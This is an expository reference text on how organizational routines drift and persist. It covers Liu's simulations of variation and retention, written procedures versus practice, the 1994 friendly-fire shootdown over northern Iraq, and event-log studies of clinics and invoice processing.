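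Liu's score has the same problem. Suppose a company's managers start doing the reference check before the interview instead of after it, until all of them do. The old order was shortlist, interview, check, offer, and the new one is shortlist, check, interview, offer. Three links have disappeared and three have been added, so the magnitude is 6, the direction is 0, and the trajectory is 0. The score also doesn't account for how often each link occurs. If managers used to skip the check in one hire out of ten and now skip it in nine out of ten, the set of links is unchanged, so even the magnitude is zero. These regressions therefore describe how tangled a routine becomes, but they are a poor guide to how far it has moved from where it began.

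### Short memories

Liu says that a routine with a short memory (low retention) locks in very quickly, no matter how strong the variation is. Liu also says that low retention with enough variation can transform a routine very quickly, which seems to conflict with the first claim.

The two-option example shows how both could be true. When R is 1, the window holds a single run, so all variety disappears at once and the next departure replaces the entire record. If V is 0.05, a 12-action routine with a memory of one run would get a new standard version after nearly half its runs. People would follow one version at a time, as in a locked-in routine, but that version would rarely last. When R is 50, the routine can hold many versions at once for a long time, and any one new departure has only a small chance of displacing the rest.

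"Lock-in" can therefore mean either a lack of variety or a lack of change. A short memory produces a lack of variety, but the routine stops changing only if people stop varying it or something filters out their variations.

The regressions do not settle whether retention slows drift. Liu compares retention to a brake because a single run counts for less when averaged with many others. In a separate regression on magnitude alone, retention has a coefficient of −0.309 after 50 runs, so networks with longer memories changed less. But a short memory also strips surplus links from a random network faster than a long one does, and the magnitude measure counts this loss in the same way as the replacement of one practice by another.

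The negative coefficient for retention in the main table is harder to explain. It means that longer memory is associated with simplification, although a longer window has room for more different runs and hence more links. Also, if longer memory slows change, it should slow simplification as much as growth. Part of the explanation may be that the effect of retention depends on variation. Judging by Liu's figures, longer memory pushes a routine towards simplicity mainly when variation is low, and hardly at all when it is high. This doesn't account for Liu's claim that routines with the very shortest memories simplify fastest, and a regression that fits a straight line to retention is poorly suited to testing that claim.

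### Selection and software

In these first experiments every run entered the record, good or bad. Liu then added two tests that a run might have to pass.

The test for *structural interdependence* requires some actions to come before others, as when a bank's customers must log in before they can transfer money. The program discards any run that breaks this order. Routines with more of these constraints changed less, though the effect was small (−0.081 after 50 runs and −0.079 after 500).

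In the test for *functional interdependence*, the program scores how well a run works and keeps the run only if it beats the average of those already in the window. The value of one action may depend on which others accompany it. Liu represented this with an NK landscape, a device from evolutionary biology in which N is the number of actions and K is the number of others that affect the value of each. When K is high, changing one action can raise or lower the run's score unpredictably, so people who change one thing at a time have trouble finding improvements. Higher interdependence reduced change over 50 runs (−0.127) but had no clear effect by 500.

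The second test changes the outcome of the two-option example (again by this reference's own calculation). Suppose that skipping the telephone call scores higher. The first hire without the call beats the average and enters the window. Hires with the call now fall below the average, so the program accepts only hires without it. The call is certain to disappear, after about 28 further hires on average, whereas before it had an 82% chance of surviving. After that, no hire can beat the average, so the window never changes again. If skipping the call scores the same or lower, hires without the call never enter the window. A strict test for improvement therefore prevents drift by luck, and once people have found the best available option, it prevents all change.

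Liu concludes that interdependence can lock a routine in, whereas other researchers had explained lock-in by the influence of the past alone. This seems sound for work with a clear and immediate score, but the harm from a skipped reference check may take two years to show, and by then many more hires have entered the record.

In the last experiments, software carried out some of the actions, and Liu assumed that those actions could not vary. A person's action varied at the full rate V if neither of its neighbors in the matrix was carried out by software, at half that rate if one was, and at a quarter if both were. In most versions, more software made a routine less likely to grow in complexity and more likely to simplify. Some of the coefficients in these tables are above 40 or below -40, which is implausibly large for standardized values, so their signs are safer to use than their sizes.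 The result also follows fairly directly from Liu's assumption that software reduces variation.

Liu acknowledges that software can have other effects. An ordering system lengthens memory by keeping past transactions. The online marketplace Taobao gave buyers and sellers a messaging tool that stored their conversations, and chatting with a seller before buying became a habit among Chinese shoppers. That tool increased both variation and retention, but Liu's experiments cover only software that restricts what people do.

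### Sudden bursts

In *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes*, Pentland, Liu and colleagues (2020) later used the same kind of network to simulate a process supported by software, adding and removing a few links at a time. The small changes had small effects for a while, but as they accumulated, the process approached a state in which one more small change could set off a burst of complexity and leave it with a substantially different structure. Benbya and three co-authors (2020), in their introduction to the journal issue containing the study, add that the dominant pattern after a burst looked very different from the initial one.

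That state is called *self-organized criticality*, and the usual example is a pile of sand. As grains are dropped on it one at a time, the slope grows steeper, until the next grain may move nothing or may start a slide that takes half the pile with it. Adding grains is enough to bring the pile to this point.

Part of the explanation may be that the number of possible runs in a routine grows much faster than the number of links. A process with ten either-or choices in a row allows 1,024 different runs. An eleventh choice adds only a few links but doubles the number of runs to 2,048. A link back to an early step can have an even larger effect, since people may then go through all those choices again.

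Pentland and colleagues predict that systems with *adaptive programming* are prone to these bursts and that systems with *deterministic programming* are not. Roughly, deterministic software fixes the order of steps in advance, whereas adaptive software adjusts it based on what has happened. Liu's earlier finding that digital steps stabilize a routine concerned software that cannot vary, which is deterministic, so it should not apply to software that learns. An AI agent that rewrites its own notes between runs looks more like the adaptive case. This is a reason to look for bursts in AI agents, but it isn't evidence that they occur, because Pentland and colleagues simulated a business process and left the prediction for others to test.

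Pentland, Liu and colleagues (2021) return to the same simulation in *Can Small Variations Accumulate into Big Changes?* and argue that lasting change requires forgetting as well as accumulation. Over a wide range of conditions, small variations led to irreversible changes, and sequences of action that had once been possible became impossible. Without forgetting, they write, variations pile up "like dirty laundry" and do not produce big changes.

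The hiring example can show why, with another calculation made for this reference. Suppose the company starts with the same ten hires, nine with the telephone call and one without, but never drops a hire from the record. Each new hire makes its own option a little more likely, but the old hires always count. The share of hires without the call eventually settles at a level that varies from run to run. That level averages 10% and has a 1 in 512 chance of being above half. Neither option ever disappears, whereas with a window of ten the call can vanish completely, because the last hire that included it can drop out of the record.

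A company that keeps every old file and consults all of them would therefore be fairly safe from losing a practice by accident. But if its managers rely only on their memory of the last few hires, even complete files won't protect the practice.

### Reasons, goals and meaning

Liu lists several things the model leaves out. The set of actions never changes, so nobody can invent a step. The inventory that a building director devised for damage assessment could appear in the model only if Liu had included it from the start. The model also has no division of labor, which Liu expects would reduce variation, since a clerk who may only file cannot decide to interview. Finally, a run doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Liu points out that 500 runs of Feldman's move-in routine would take 500 years, while a routine that people perform hundreds of times a day might reach 500 runs within a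 day.

Nobody in this line of research has obtained values for V and R from observation either. Liu's interviews provided the size and shape of real routines but no estimates of variation, retention or selection. Liu asked interviewees how many previous situations they kept in mind as they worked, which is close to R, but the dissertation reports no figure for it. Liu thought that detailed workflow records would make variation easy to measure, but that retention would still be hard to measure.

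In an organization, R would also have to summarize what many different people remember. In *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, Miller, Choi and Pentland (2012) instead simulated networks of individuals with three kinds of memory: procedural (knowing how to do a task), declarative (knowing facts about it) and transactive (knowing who else can do it). A company in which one experienced clerk remembers everything might have the same R in Liu's model as a company in which ten clerks each remember a little, but only the first would lose most of its memory of past runs when a single person retired.

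A more basic problem is that the matrix records which action follows which but not why, so the program can join pieces of different runs. Suppose that in one of its last ten hires, the company that usually checks references after the interview checked them before it. The matrix then contains a link from shortlist to interview, from the nine ordinary hires, and a link from interview to offer, from the unusual one. By this reference's calculation, the next run has a 9% chance of joining these two links and going from shortlist to interview to offer with no reference check, which no manager has ever done. The chance that it reproduces the unusual hire as it happened is 0.1%.

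People do sometimes combine habits in this way, and they may well lose a step when they do. But the manager called early because the candidate had another offer. A colleague who understood that would copy the whole maneuver, and only in similar cases. The model represents her hire only as a loose set of links that spreads or dies out by chance.

The basic version has no goals, and the version with functional selection has only one, which never changes. A single score cannot represent the disagreement between the housing department's building directors and central administrators about whether uniform staff were a good result. It also cannot represent the move-in administrators, whose standards kept rising. In Liu's model, a run has to beat the average of recent runs, so the standard rises for a while, but what counts as better stays the same.

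The matrix also leaves out what an action means to the people involved. Geiger and Schröder argue that a rule can remain in force after someone breaks it. If a manager skips the reference check and her director reprimands her, her colleagues will probably be more careful to make the call next time. If the director doesn't object, they may start to skip it too. Both hires add one to the same count in the history matrix.

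## Written procedures and the gap between rule and practice

The history matrix in Liu's model does not include written rules. If two companies' last ten hires had been alike, the model would give both the same chances for their next hire, even if one had a six-page hiring policy and the other had none. Yet organizations write procedures largely to keep people doing the work the same way. If procedures reliably did this, a well-documented routine would hardly drift.

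### The poster in the workshop

A hiring policy differs from both an actual hire and the general idea of hiring that the participants share. Pentland and Feldman illustrated the difference in 2005 with car mechanics who laughed at a poster their management had put up with the words "The customer is always right".

The mechanics in this workshop presumably share an idea of how to deal with customers, and this pattern differs from the poster. It probably includes the knowledge that customers are often wrong about their cars. When a customer insists on the wrong repair, a mechanic may talk her out of it, or he may do as she asks because the manager is standing there. So the poster can affect what he does even if nobody in the workshop believes it.

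D'Adderio (2011), in *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, takes two comparisons from Pentland and Feldman's article. Comparing a rule with the participants' general idea of the routine shows how far their views diverge from the rule. Comparing the rule with what they do shows how much control the people who wrote it have. In the workshop, the views diverge widely from the rule, but management may still have a good deal of control whenever a manager is within earshot.

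Managers often design a procedure or a piece of software and expect the pattern of work to follow. In *Designing routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) use a failed software implementation to argue that this approach does not suit routines. A designer can perfect the artifact without changing the performances that produce the pattern. In D'Adderio's reading, such designers have confused the artifact with the ostensive aspect, the general idea of the routine. The attempt can even make work more varied, as in a study by Berente and others, cited by Feldman and colleagues, where efforts to impose the same controls across an enterprise led to a wide range of unanticipated local adaptations.

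### Cases the text does not cover

Suppose a company requires managers to check two references after the interview. One candidate has had only one employer. Another's former boss has died, and a third used to work for a firm that confirms only dates of employment. The personnel office could add a clause for each case, but the new clauses would create doubtful cases of their own. If managers may accept "a comparable source" in place of a missing employer, someone has to decide whether the organizer of a charity run is comparable.

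D'Adderio traces the general point to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that a rule can't determine a course of action, because people can interpret the rule to fit any action. A second rule on how to interpret the first wouldn't help, since people would have to interpret that one too, so at some point they have to use judgment.

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, contrasts the view that people follow procedures by rote with the view that applying them takes real mental work. He describes a double bind in which people can fail by sticking to a procedure when the situation requires them to adapt it, or by trying to adapt it and doing so badly. For example, a manager fails to adapt if she turns away an excellent candidate because the person who was supposed to give the reference has died, and she adapts badly if she accepts the word of the candidate's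 cousin instead.

### Framing and overflowing

D'Adderio argues that written procedures are more than decoration. People can always reinterpret or reject a rule in theory, but in practice they often do what is easiest, which may well be to use a form or piece of software that is ready to hand. Plenty of people at work would still call procedures mostly decoration. Booth (2020), in *Nobody Follows the Process Anyway*, studied how process descriptions affect the work in a product development project at a multinational infrastructure company, and notes that people often frown on such descriptions.

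D'Adderio (2008), in *The performativity of routines*, describes procedure and practice as adapting to each other in a repeating cycle. A procedure *frames* the work by narrowing what people consider doing, and practice moves toward the text. But the frame is never complete, and practice *overflows* it when people meet a case it doesn't fit or want something it rules out. In *reframing*, text and practice converge again when managers enforce the text or somebody rewrites it. Gao and Yang (2023), in *Identifying the Impact of Artifacts-Based Exploration and Exploitation on Routines' Formation Dynamics*, built a simulation around this cycle. In their account, framing limits the options people search through, and overflowing opens up new ones.

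D'Adderio took the approach from sociologists who study markets. One of them, Donald MacKenzie, distinguished cases where using an economic model makes the economy more like the model from cases where it makes the economy less like it. Written procedures can presumably also bring practice closer to the rule or move it further away. A form with a space for each referee's comments will probably prompt managers to make more calls. A target of three references per candidate might lead busy managers to phone whoever picks up fastest, which could make the checks less useful than they were before the target.

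D'Adderio's main case was the *engineering freeze* at a leading car manufacturer, a deadline meant to stop engineers from changing a vehicle's design. The company had built the freeze procedure into its software, which program managers, the IT department and manufacturing staff used to hold the engineers to the deadline. They partly succeeded, but the engineers kept some freedom to make substantial changes late in the process. Each department had to accept part of what the others wanted, so the company's actual practice was a compromise that no single department had planned.

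The software also favored the design engineers' view of a vehicle. It classified parts as they did, in a hierarchy of larger and smaller components, which clashed with the logical statements that production engineers used. A procedure can therefore reflect the outcome of old arguments and shape the work of people who took no part in them.

In another of D'Adderio's studies, a global manufacturer was transferring a complex production process from one site to another, using a computer model that contained a coded version of all the routines involved. The model brought assumptions from the original site and shaped how people worked at the new one, but the model and its procedures also changed as people used them.

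The cycle describes such histories better than it predicts them, because an observer can count any convergence as framing and any divergence as overflowing. D'Adderio's explanation of when rules bind is easier to test. She gives four reasons why people rarely bypass rules in software, even when they can. They get used to the rules and stop questioning them. Colleagues in other departments rely on the same system, so they may not be able to take account of work done outside it. The system makes people's actions visible, so supervisors can easily check whether they complied. Changing the software also takes time and programming skill that users often lack.

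A rule on a website that nobody checks has almost none of this support. But suppose the payroll system will not issue a contract until someone has entered the date of a reference check. The check can then no longer disappear by chance, as it could in a model where managers copied their last ten hires. Its quality can still drift, because the system would accept the date whether the check was a two-minute call or a half-hour conversation.

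### The shootdown over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters all belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a multinational mission to protect Kurdish refugees and keep Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that directed the mission's air traffic, was in contact with both groups.

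Snook, an Army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, concluded in *Friendly Fire* that the people involved had behaved just as theory would predict. His explanation is *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". As the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes his argument, the same fixed rules apply everywhere, while tasks vary from place to place and change over time, so people develop workarounds that suit their own part of the job. These workarounds build up unnoticed until units whose practices have diverged need to coordinate.

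*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes several cases in which practice departed from procedure. The enroute controller on the AWACS handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to the zone controller when they entered it. He normally kept control of helicopters himself. They usually flew just inside the boundary and soon left, so handing them over twice per trip probably seemed inefficient. On April 14 the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The enroute controller thought they were still near the edge, and nobody had told the zone controller about them.

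The fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered. The Black Hawk helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but the fighter pilots didn't know about it. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for traffic outside the zone. Someone had presented this to the mission's commander as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots had orders to turn off the anti-jamming mode when they talked to certain types of aircraft, but the list didn't include Black Hawks.

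Only some pilots received the helicopters' flight schedules. The leader of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The leader of the F-15 squadron had no such reason and did not ask. The mission's commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter flights in their daily briefing, and assumed that every squadron had the same information.

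Each of these arrangements made sense to the people who used it, but together they gave the F-15 pilots good reason to believe that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The pilots failed to identify the two helicopters electronically and flew past them too fast and too far away to be likely to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and both pilots fired.

It is less clear how much of this was drift. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which kept the two controllers from sitting together as usual. Leveson and colleagues object that the enroute controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Their objection shifts the explanation from bad luck toward local practice. But they say only that the practice had "probably" evolved over time, and nobody seems to have traced when it began.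 They also found that the AWACS crews had no written procedure for helicopters in the zone, so the controllers were filling a gap in the rules as much as departing from them.

Some of the other causes were decisions, including the exception to the sweep, which someone in authority granted. After a reorganization in 1991, the mission lost the post responsible for communication between the Army helicopters' headquarters and the air component, but nobody updated the operations plan. Leveson and colleagues call this *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of an organization changes and the parts that depend on it do not.

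The pilots' conduct fits Snook's explanation least well. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that their orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them, but they did not make the report. About a week earlier, the air component's director of operations had reminded fighter pilots of this duty after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept. Officials of the mission told GAO that F-15 pilots had a discipline problem and that these two had no need to hurry. Ignoring a recent reminder is hard to describe as slow, unnoticed drift, although a representative of the Air Force's investigation board said that making the report "may not have been common practice".

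Hindsight also makes it difficult to tell which mistakes were dangerous and which were a normal part of the work. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes in the events leading up to the shootdown, but we have no similar count from an uneventful day in the same zone.

### Harmful drift and useful adaptation

Feldman might have treated some of these departures as learning. The AWACS controllers had found what seemed to them a better way to do a job they knew well, as had the building directors who took up the damage inventory in her housing study.

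Researchers disagree partly about what to compare practice with. Snook compares it with the written procedure, whereas researchers in routine dynamics compare it with earlier practice. A company that has never followed its policy on references has a wide gap between rule and practice but no drift. If the policy doesn't specify how many people interview a candidate, the number can rise from one to six over the years without anybody breaking a rule. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show whether a practice has changed, or whether a change did any harm.

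It is more useful to ask whether the departure still serves the rule's purpose. The inventory served the directors' educational purpose better than the old inspection did. Handovers let the zone controller know who was in the zone. When his colleague skipped them for helicopters, this was compatible with that purpose only as long as the helicopters stayed near the boundary.

This is also why success in ordinary conditions is poor evidence that departing from a rule is safe. Many rules exist for rare situations, and people can skip them for years before such a situation arises. Each uneventful trip along the boundary made the controllers' practice seem safe, but it didn't test what would happen on a longer flight. The directors, by contrast, dealt every year with the parents and students their inspections affected.

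Perhaps the most important question is whether the people who rely on a rule know that others have stopped following it. The exception to the fighter sweep might have been harmless if the fighter pilots had known about it. Because they didn't, their own orders were misleading. The routine contact that might have informed them had dwindled, and no one from the helicopter detachment had attended the air component's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

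Finally, someone has to watch for harm and be able to act on it. According to Leveson and colleagues, one safety requirement the mission failed to meet was monitoring to ensure that local adaptations stayed within safe limits. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown. The mission's leaders knew that practice in the zone differed from training in the United States, so they had experienced staff fly with each new AWACS crew to explain how people really did things there. On April 14 a new crew was on duty, but one of the experienced staff was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone off to read and nap.

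In its guidance *Does accepting that there is a gap between "work-as-imagined" vs "work-as-done" legitimize non-compliance?*, the Norwegian industry federation Norsk Industri offers people at work a simpler test: follow the rules, and speak up if you can't. This would alert people to many of the departures that affect them. It works less well for drift, because people who don't know they have departed from a rule can't report it.

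The same departure can pass these tests at first and fail them later. The first manager to call a referee before the interview could judge the result within days. Once all the managers use the calls to decide whom to interview, the company loses good candidates whom an interview would have identified, and it is unlikely to find out because it never meets them.

After the shootdown, the Defense Department and the Air Force took hundreds of corrective actions, which included adding the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily orders. This brought the orders into line with flights that had long been part of the mission. The operations plan, by contrast, had stayed the same for more than two years while the organization around it changed. An unchanged text therefore does not show that practice has stayed the same, and this also applies to a system prompt, which is an artifact too.

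A close match between a written procedure and practice does not show that the practice has stayed the same, because someone may have revised the text. Suppose managers start checking references before the interview instead of after it, and the personnel director rewrites the hiring policy to match. An auditor who compares the new policy with that year's hires will find no discrepancy. She would need records of earlier hires to discover that the company used to interview people it now rejects without an interview.

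## What studies of working organizations found about change and continuity

Many organizations now do much of their work through software that records each step and when it happened. These records, called *event logs*, can cover thousands of runs of a routine over several years, whereas Feldman saw about four runs of each routine in the housing department. Researchers have used event logs to test whether routines change without an outside cause. Fieldwork, a laboratory experiment and simulations have dealt more with continuity, including how a routine carries on after the people who knew it have left.

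### Comparing networks over time

To measure change, researchers divide a log into periods, build an action network for each, and compare the networks. In *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, Pentland, Vaast and Wolf (2020) choose a list of actions, count how often each action directly follows each of the others during, say, one day, and write the counts as a row of numbers. They then calculate the *cosine similarity* of two rows, which is 1 if the two days have the same links in the same proportions and 0 if they have no links in common.

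A routine can produce many different sequences of actions without changing. Pentland and two co-authors had earlier found more than 1,000 different sequences in the approval of invoices, and a single unchanging network can produce that many. A routine changes, in this sense, only if links appear, disappear or become more or less frequent. Each period therefore has to include enough runs to distinguish a change in frequency from chance. For example, managers might check references after the interview in 90 of 100 hires one year and in 70 of 100 the next. If the underlying habit had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. With only 10 hires a year, a fall from 9 to 7 would be very weak evidence of change.

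The results also depend on which periods are compared. Pentland, Haerem and Khaledi (2014), in *Using Action Networks to Detect Change in Repetitive Patterns of Action*, moved a dividing date through a log and correlated the networks on either side of it to find when a change happened and its relative size. This works well for sudden changes, but comparing neighboring periods can miss drift. Suppose that over 100 weeks the share of managers who call referees before the interview rises steadily from none to all. If the network recorded only that choice, the similarity between one week and the next would never fall below 0.999, but the similarity between the first and last weeks would be 0. Comparing every period with the same early one solves this problem, and the 2020 study used both kinds of comparison.

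A log can show when a routine changed and by how much, but not why. It also contains only what the software records, so a hiring log would show that a manager opened an application, but not whether she read it. *Theorizing Routines with Computational Sequence Analysis* notes that researchers have tended to assume routines are directly observable in such data.

### Invoices in four organizations

Pentland, Hærem and Hillison (2011), in *The (N)Ever-Changing World*, used logs of invoice processing in four organizations to test two competing theories. The older theory predicts that a routine will produce a few stable sequences of action and that most unusual sequences will come from unusual invoices. The newer theory predicts many sequences that change over time for reasons internal to the routine.

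The logs contained hundreds of different sequences, and these changed significantly within five months without any apparent outside intervention. Atypical sequences were associated with the experience of the people handling the invoices, but not with large invoices from unusual suppliers. More automation increased variation in some circumstances, although Liu assumed in the simulations that software reduces it.

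The changes did not seem to reflect learning or better performance either, which makes them look more like the chance process in Liu's model than like the changes in the housing department. They are probably the most direct evidence of drift from any event log.

Hillison's (2009) dissertation on related data, *Digitally-Enabled Organizational Routines at the Organization-Environment Boundary*, shows how hard it is to rule out an outside cause. He took a random sample of 2,000 invoices that a Norwegian construction company had handled between June 2005 and May 2006. He treated invoice entry and approval as separate sequences, and tested whether each had the same transition probabilities in both halves of the year. If nothing had changed, the test statistic should have been around 255 for entry and 399 for approval. It was 2,664 and 5,727, so both had clearly changed, although the test doesn't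 measure how much.

Hillison then divided the year into quarters. Entry was alike in the first two quarters and alike in the last two, so the break came at the end of the calendar year. Approval was also alike in the first two quarters, but it differed in the third and again in the fourth. Hillison had expected strong seasonal effects in a northern European construction company, and he accepts that they could explain part of the result.

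The mix of invoices is another possible explanation. Hillison found that clerks handled invoices below about 1,200 kroner differently from larger ones, and invoices from frequent suppliers differently from those from rare suppliers. This need not contradict the 2011 result, because a type of invoice can have its own usual sequence without that sequence being atypical. If building slows in winter and small invoices make up more of the total, the network will change even though the clerks treat each invoice as before. Hillison also reports that a related analysis of similar data found change over time in only three of the four organizations.

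### Changes that nobody in the clinics had noticed

Pentland, Vaast and Wolf applied their method to four dermatology clinics at the University of Rochester Medical Center. Their log covered record keeping in more than 57,000 patient visits during 2016 and 2017, with an average of 133 events per visit. The network hardly changed for months at a time, but it shifted abruptly on four dates, in all four clinics at once. The physicians and other staff were unaware of the shifts, and the IT staff confirmed that there had been no system upgrade.

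The researchers eventually found two causes. On June 7, 2016, the hospital had added controls on access to psychiatric records. Dermatologists rarely need those records, so they never saw the controls, but the system logged them at every visit. The other three dates marked the start or end of flu season, during which staff ask each patient about vaccination. They had not thought of this as a change because it happens every year. The explanation seems right but incomplete. The log begins in January 2016, during what should have been flu season, yet the article lists no shift that April, when the season should have ended.

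Neither cause was drift, and the privacy controls may have changed only what the system recorded, not what the dermatologists did. These findings also weaken the inference from the invoice logs, where the researchers saw no apparent outside cause. The changes at the clinics had no apparent outside cause after the first round of questions either, and if the researchers had stopped there, the clinics would have looked like a good example of routines changing from within.

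The long quiet periods are evidence against rapid drift, at least in work that people do through shared software, but they do not rule out slow or minor drift. Pentland and colleagues mention that the structure also changed gradually at times, but they explain only the sudden shifts. Cosine similarity also gives most weight to the most frequent links, so a rare step could disappear with almost no effect on the score. In *Visualizing Routine Dynamics in Outpatient Medical Clinics with Topological Data Analysis*, Zhang, Wolf and colleagues later used the same kind of log to follow clinics through the COVID-19 pandemic, another outside shock.

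### Which links survived a software upgrade

In October 2019, a medical center upgraded its electronic records system, adding 40 possible actions and removing 60. In *Path Coherence and Disruption in Routine Dynamics*, Kim, Pentland and colleagues (2025) compared patient visits from the three weeks before the upgrade and the three weeks after it, 4,885 in all, at five clinics in dermatology, orthopedics and pediatric oncology. Depending on the clinic and the level of detail, 16% to 36% of the links between actions survived. Many new links formed, so most of the networks of actions stayed about the same size or shrank a little.

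Despite those low percentages, the clinics went on checking patients in, taking their vital signs and examining them. The percentages are low partly because Kim and colleagues defined each node in their more detailed network as an action by a particular person at a particular workstation. If one nurse recorded a patient's temperature in September and another did so in November, that counted as a different node with different links. The earlier clinic study left out people and places, and found months of near-stability.

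Kim and colleagues also don't compare two ordinary three-week periods, so we can't tell how many links would have disappeared anyway as shifts changed and different patients came in. Their remark that paths were forming and dissolving "all the time" suggests that many would have.

Their main finding was that a link between two actions was more likely to survive if the same person carried out both or if both took place at the same workstation. In the detailed network, the odds of survival were about 15 times as high with the same person and about 8 times as high with the same workstation. In a coarser network that showed only how work passed between people and places, the figures were about 19 and 10. Repetition mattered much less. Kim and colleagues call this continuity of person and place *path coherence*. They present it as an association, and note that it could stand for personal habits,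 skills, equipment or several other things. The finding still suggests that a disruption is most likely to break a routine where one person hands work to another.

They also describe a change that did come from within. Primary care physicians faced long queues when they referred patients to dermatology, so they began asking dermatologists for advice instead. The clinics started to provide these "e-consults" and eventually made them part of the referral process. In an event log, this would appear as a new link that became more common, but the queue that led physicians to try it might not appear.

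### Why a flexible routine can persist

In *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines*, Howard-Grenville argued that a flexible routine at a high-tech manufacturer persisted because it was tied to the rest of the organization, including its technology, culture and ways of coordinating work. People could carry out the routine differently on a given occasion, but a lasting change would have required others to adjust too.

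In hiring, for example, a manager can interview candidates over lunch without affecting anyone else. But making offers before the finance director has approved the post would conflict with the budget calendar, the payroll system and the expectations of every other department. That change can fail even if nobody opposes it, simply because her colleagues keep doing their own work as usual. A routine may therefore drift a lot in the steps that affect nobody else and very little in the steps that other routines depend on.

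In a 2011 study of a research institute, Claus Rerup and Feldman found that when the institute's routines caused problems, staff tried other ways of working, and this trial and error also changed the assumptions they acted on. A failed attempt could therefore have a lasting effect even if nobody repeated it, because people had learned something about what their organization would allow. A count of actions would include the attempt once but not what people learned from it.

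### When the people leave

Summer camps have extreme staff turnover. They close at the end of each season, and many of the people who open them the next year have never worked there. In a 2007 article, Jeremy Birnholtz, Michael Cohen and Susannah Hoch studied one such camp, which they called Camp Poplar Grove, and asked how it became recognizably the same camp each summer although no two seasons were alike. They concluded that returning staff brought back habits that fitted together. When one of them began an activity in the usual way, this prompted the others to do their parts, and newcomers learned by joining in.

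Cohen had studied such habits in a 1994 laboratory experiment with Paul Bacdayan. Pairs of people played a card game in which each partner could make only certain moves, so they had to cooperate to get a particular card to its target. With practice, the pairs became faster and more reliable, and they repeated the same sequences of moves, sometimes even when the cards allowed a shorter one. Cohen and Bacdayan took this as a sign of procedural memory. Each player had learned only half of the sequence, and the other's move cued it. Pairs playing cards for a short time differ greatly from a company, and the experiment provides more evidence about why habits persist than about what happens when one partner is replaced.

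To explore turnover, Hauke, Achter and Meyer rebuilt Miller, Choi and Pentland's simulation in *Theory Development Via Replicated Simulations and the Added Value of Standards* (2020). The simulated workers each have one skill and use their memories of tasks and colleagues to solve a problem of ten tasks in a fixed order. The replication reproduced the original patterns but needed 5,000 runs of each experiment to get stable averages, whereas the original used 100.

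An organization of 30 workers needed about 88 steps to solve its first problem, because the workers did not know who could do what and had to approach colleagues at random. By the 25th problem it needed about 10, the minimum. After the 50th problem, Hauke and colleagues reordered the tasks. The next problem took 58 steps, and the 100th still took 23, because workers kept acting on their memory of the old order.

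In another experiment, an organization of 50 workers had to learn a new order of tasks, and in some cases it lost staff at the same time. The first problem after the change took 63 steps if nobody left, 73 if 30 workers remained, and 83 if only 10 remained. The smallest group then learned the new order fastest. Losing people therefore destroyed useful knowledge, but it also seems to have removed obstacles to a new routine.

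Hauke and colleagues also added 40 newcomers to an organization of 10. If the newcomers had no memory of what to do, they learned the existing routine, and performance returned to its best level. If they arrived with random habits from elsewhere, performance stayed lower in the long run because the newcomers never completely unlearned those habits. When the task changed as the newcomers arrived, the pattern reversed. The first result may help explain why a camp could absorb so many new people every summer, since young counselors in their first job have few habits to unlearn.

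The simulated workers also kept traces of old routines. After 50 identical problems, they faced 50 more with the tasks in random order. By the end of the second set, each step of the original sequence still made up 2% to 3% of all transitions, compared with about 1% for most other pairs of tasks. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the model's assumptions against real organizations. The model shows that memories spread among individuals could preserve a routine that no longer serves any purpose, but not how often they do.

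### When a changed routine is still the same one

When we say that a routine has drifted, we assume that it is still the same routine and not a new one that replaced it. We could call Camp Poplar Grove the same camp each summer because it has the same task, because its activities are recognizable, or because each season grew out of the last.

The easiest test of whether a routine is still the same one is whether people still do the same task. The clinics pass it, since staff documented patient visits both before and after the upgrade. Pentland and Rueter's *Organizational Routines as Grammars of Action* similarly defines a routine as a set of functionally similar patterns. It examined 168 service interactions and found that most followed such a pattern, even though they were full of exceptions and interruptions. But a company that dismisses its personnel office and pays an agency to supply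 staff would also pass the test, because it still fills its vacancies, and few people would call this the old hiring routine in a new form. The test can also fail a routine that its participants consider unchanged. In the housing department Feldman studied, the purpose of damage assessment changed from recovering costs to teaching students to look after a room, yet the staff still regarded it as the same part of closing the halls.

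We could distinguish the agency from the personnel office by their recognizable steps, but whether a routine has stayed the same depends on how finely we divide those steps. The clinics' routine survived the upgrade intact if we look only at check-in, vital signs and examination, but most of it disappeared in a few weeks if we look at particular people and workstations. Gradual change is also a problem, because hiring may look familiar from one year to the next and still be unrecognizable to a manager who left ten years ago.

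A routine passes a test of unbroken descent if people learned the present version from earlier runs. The test handles gradual change well because each small step preserves the connection. It also fits the camp, which stops for most of the year but reopens with people who remember it. And it explains why two companies can have identical hiring steps without sharing a routine, since neither learned from the other. But the test sets no limit on how much a routine may change. If a company's interviews gradually turned into a training course for people it had already hired, the course would descend from the hiring routine but would not be a hiring routine. A routine can also split, as when two departments learn the same practice and then change it in different ways.

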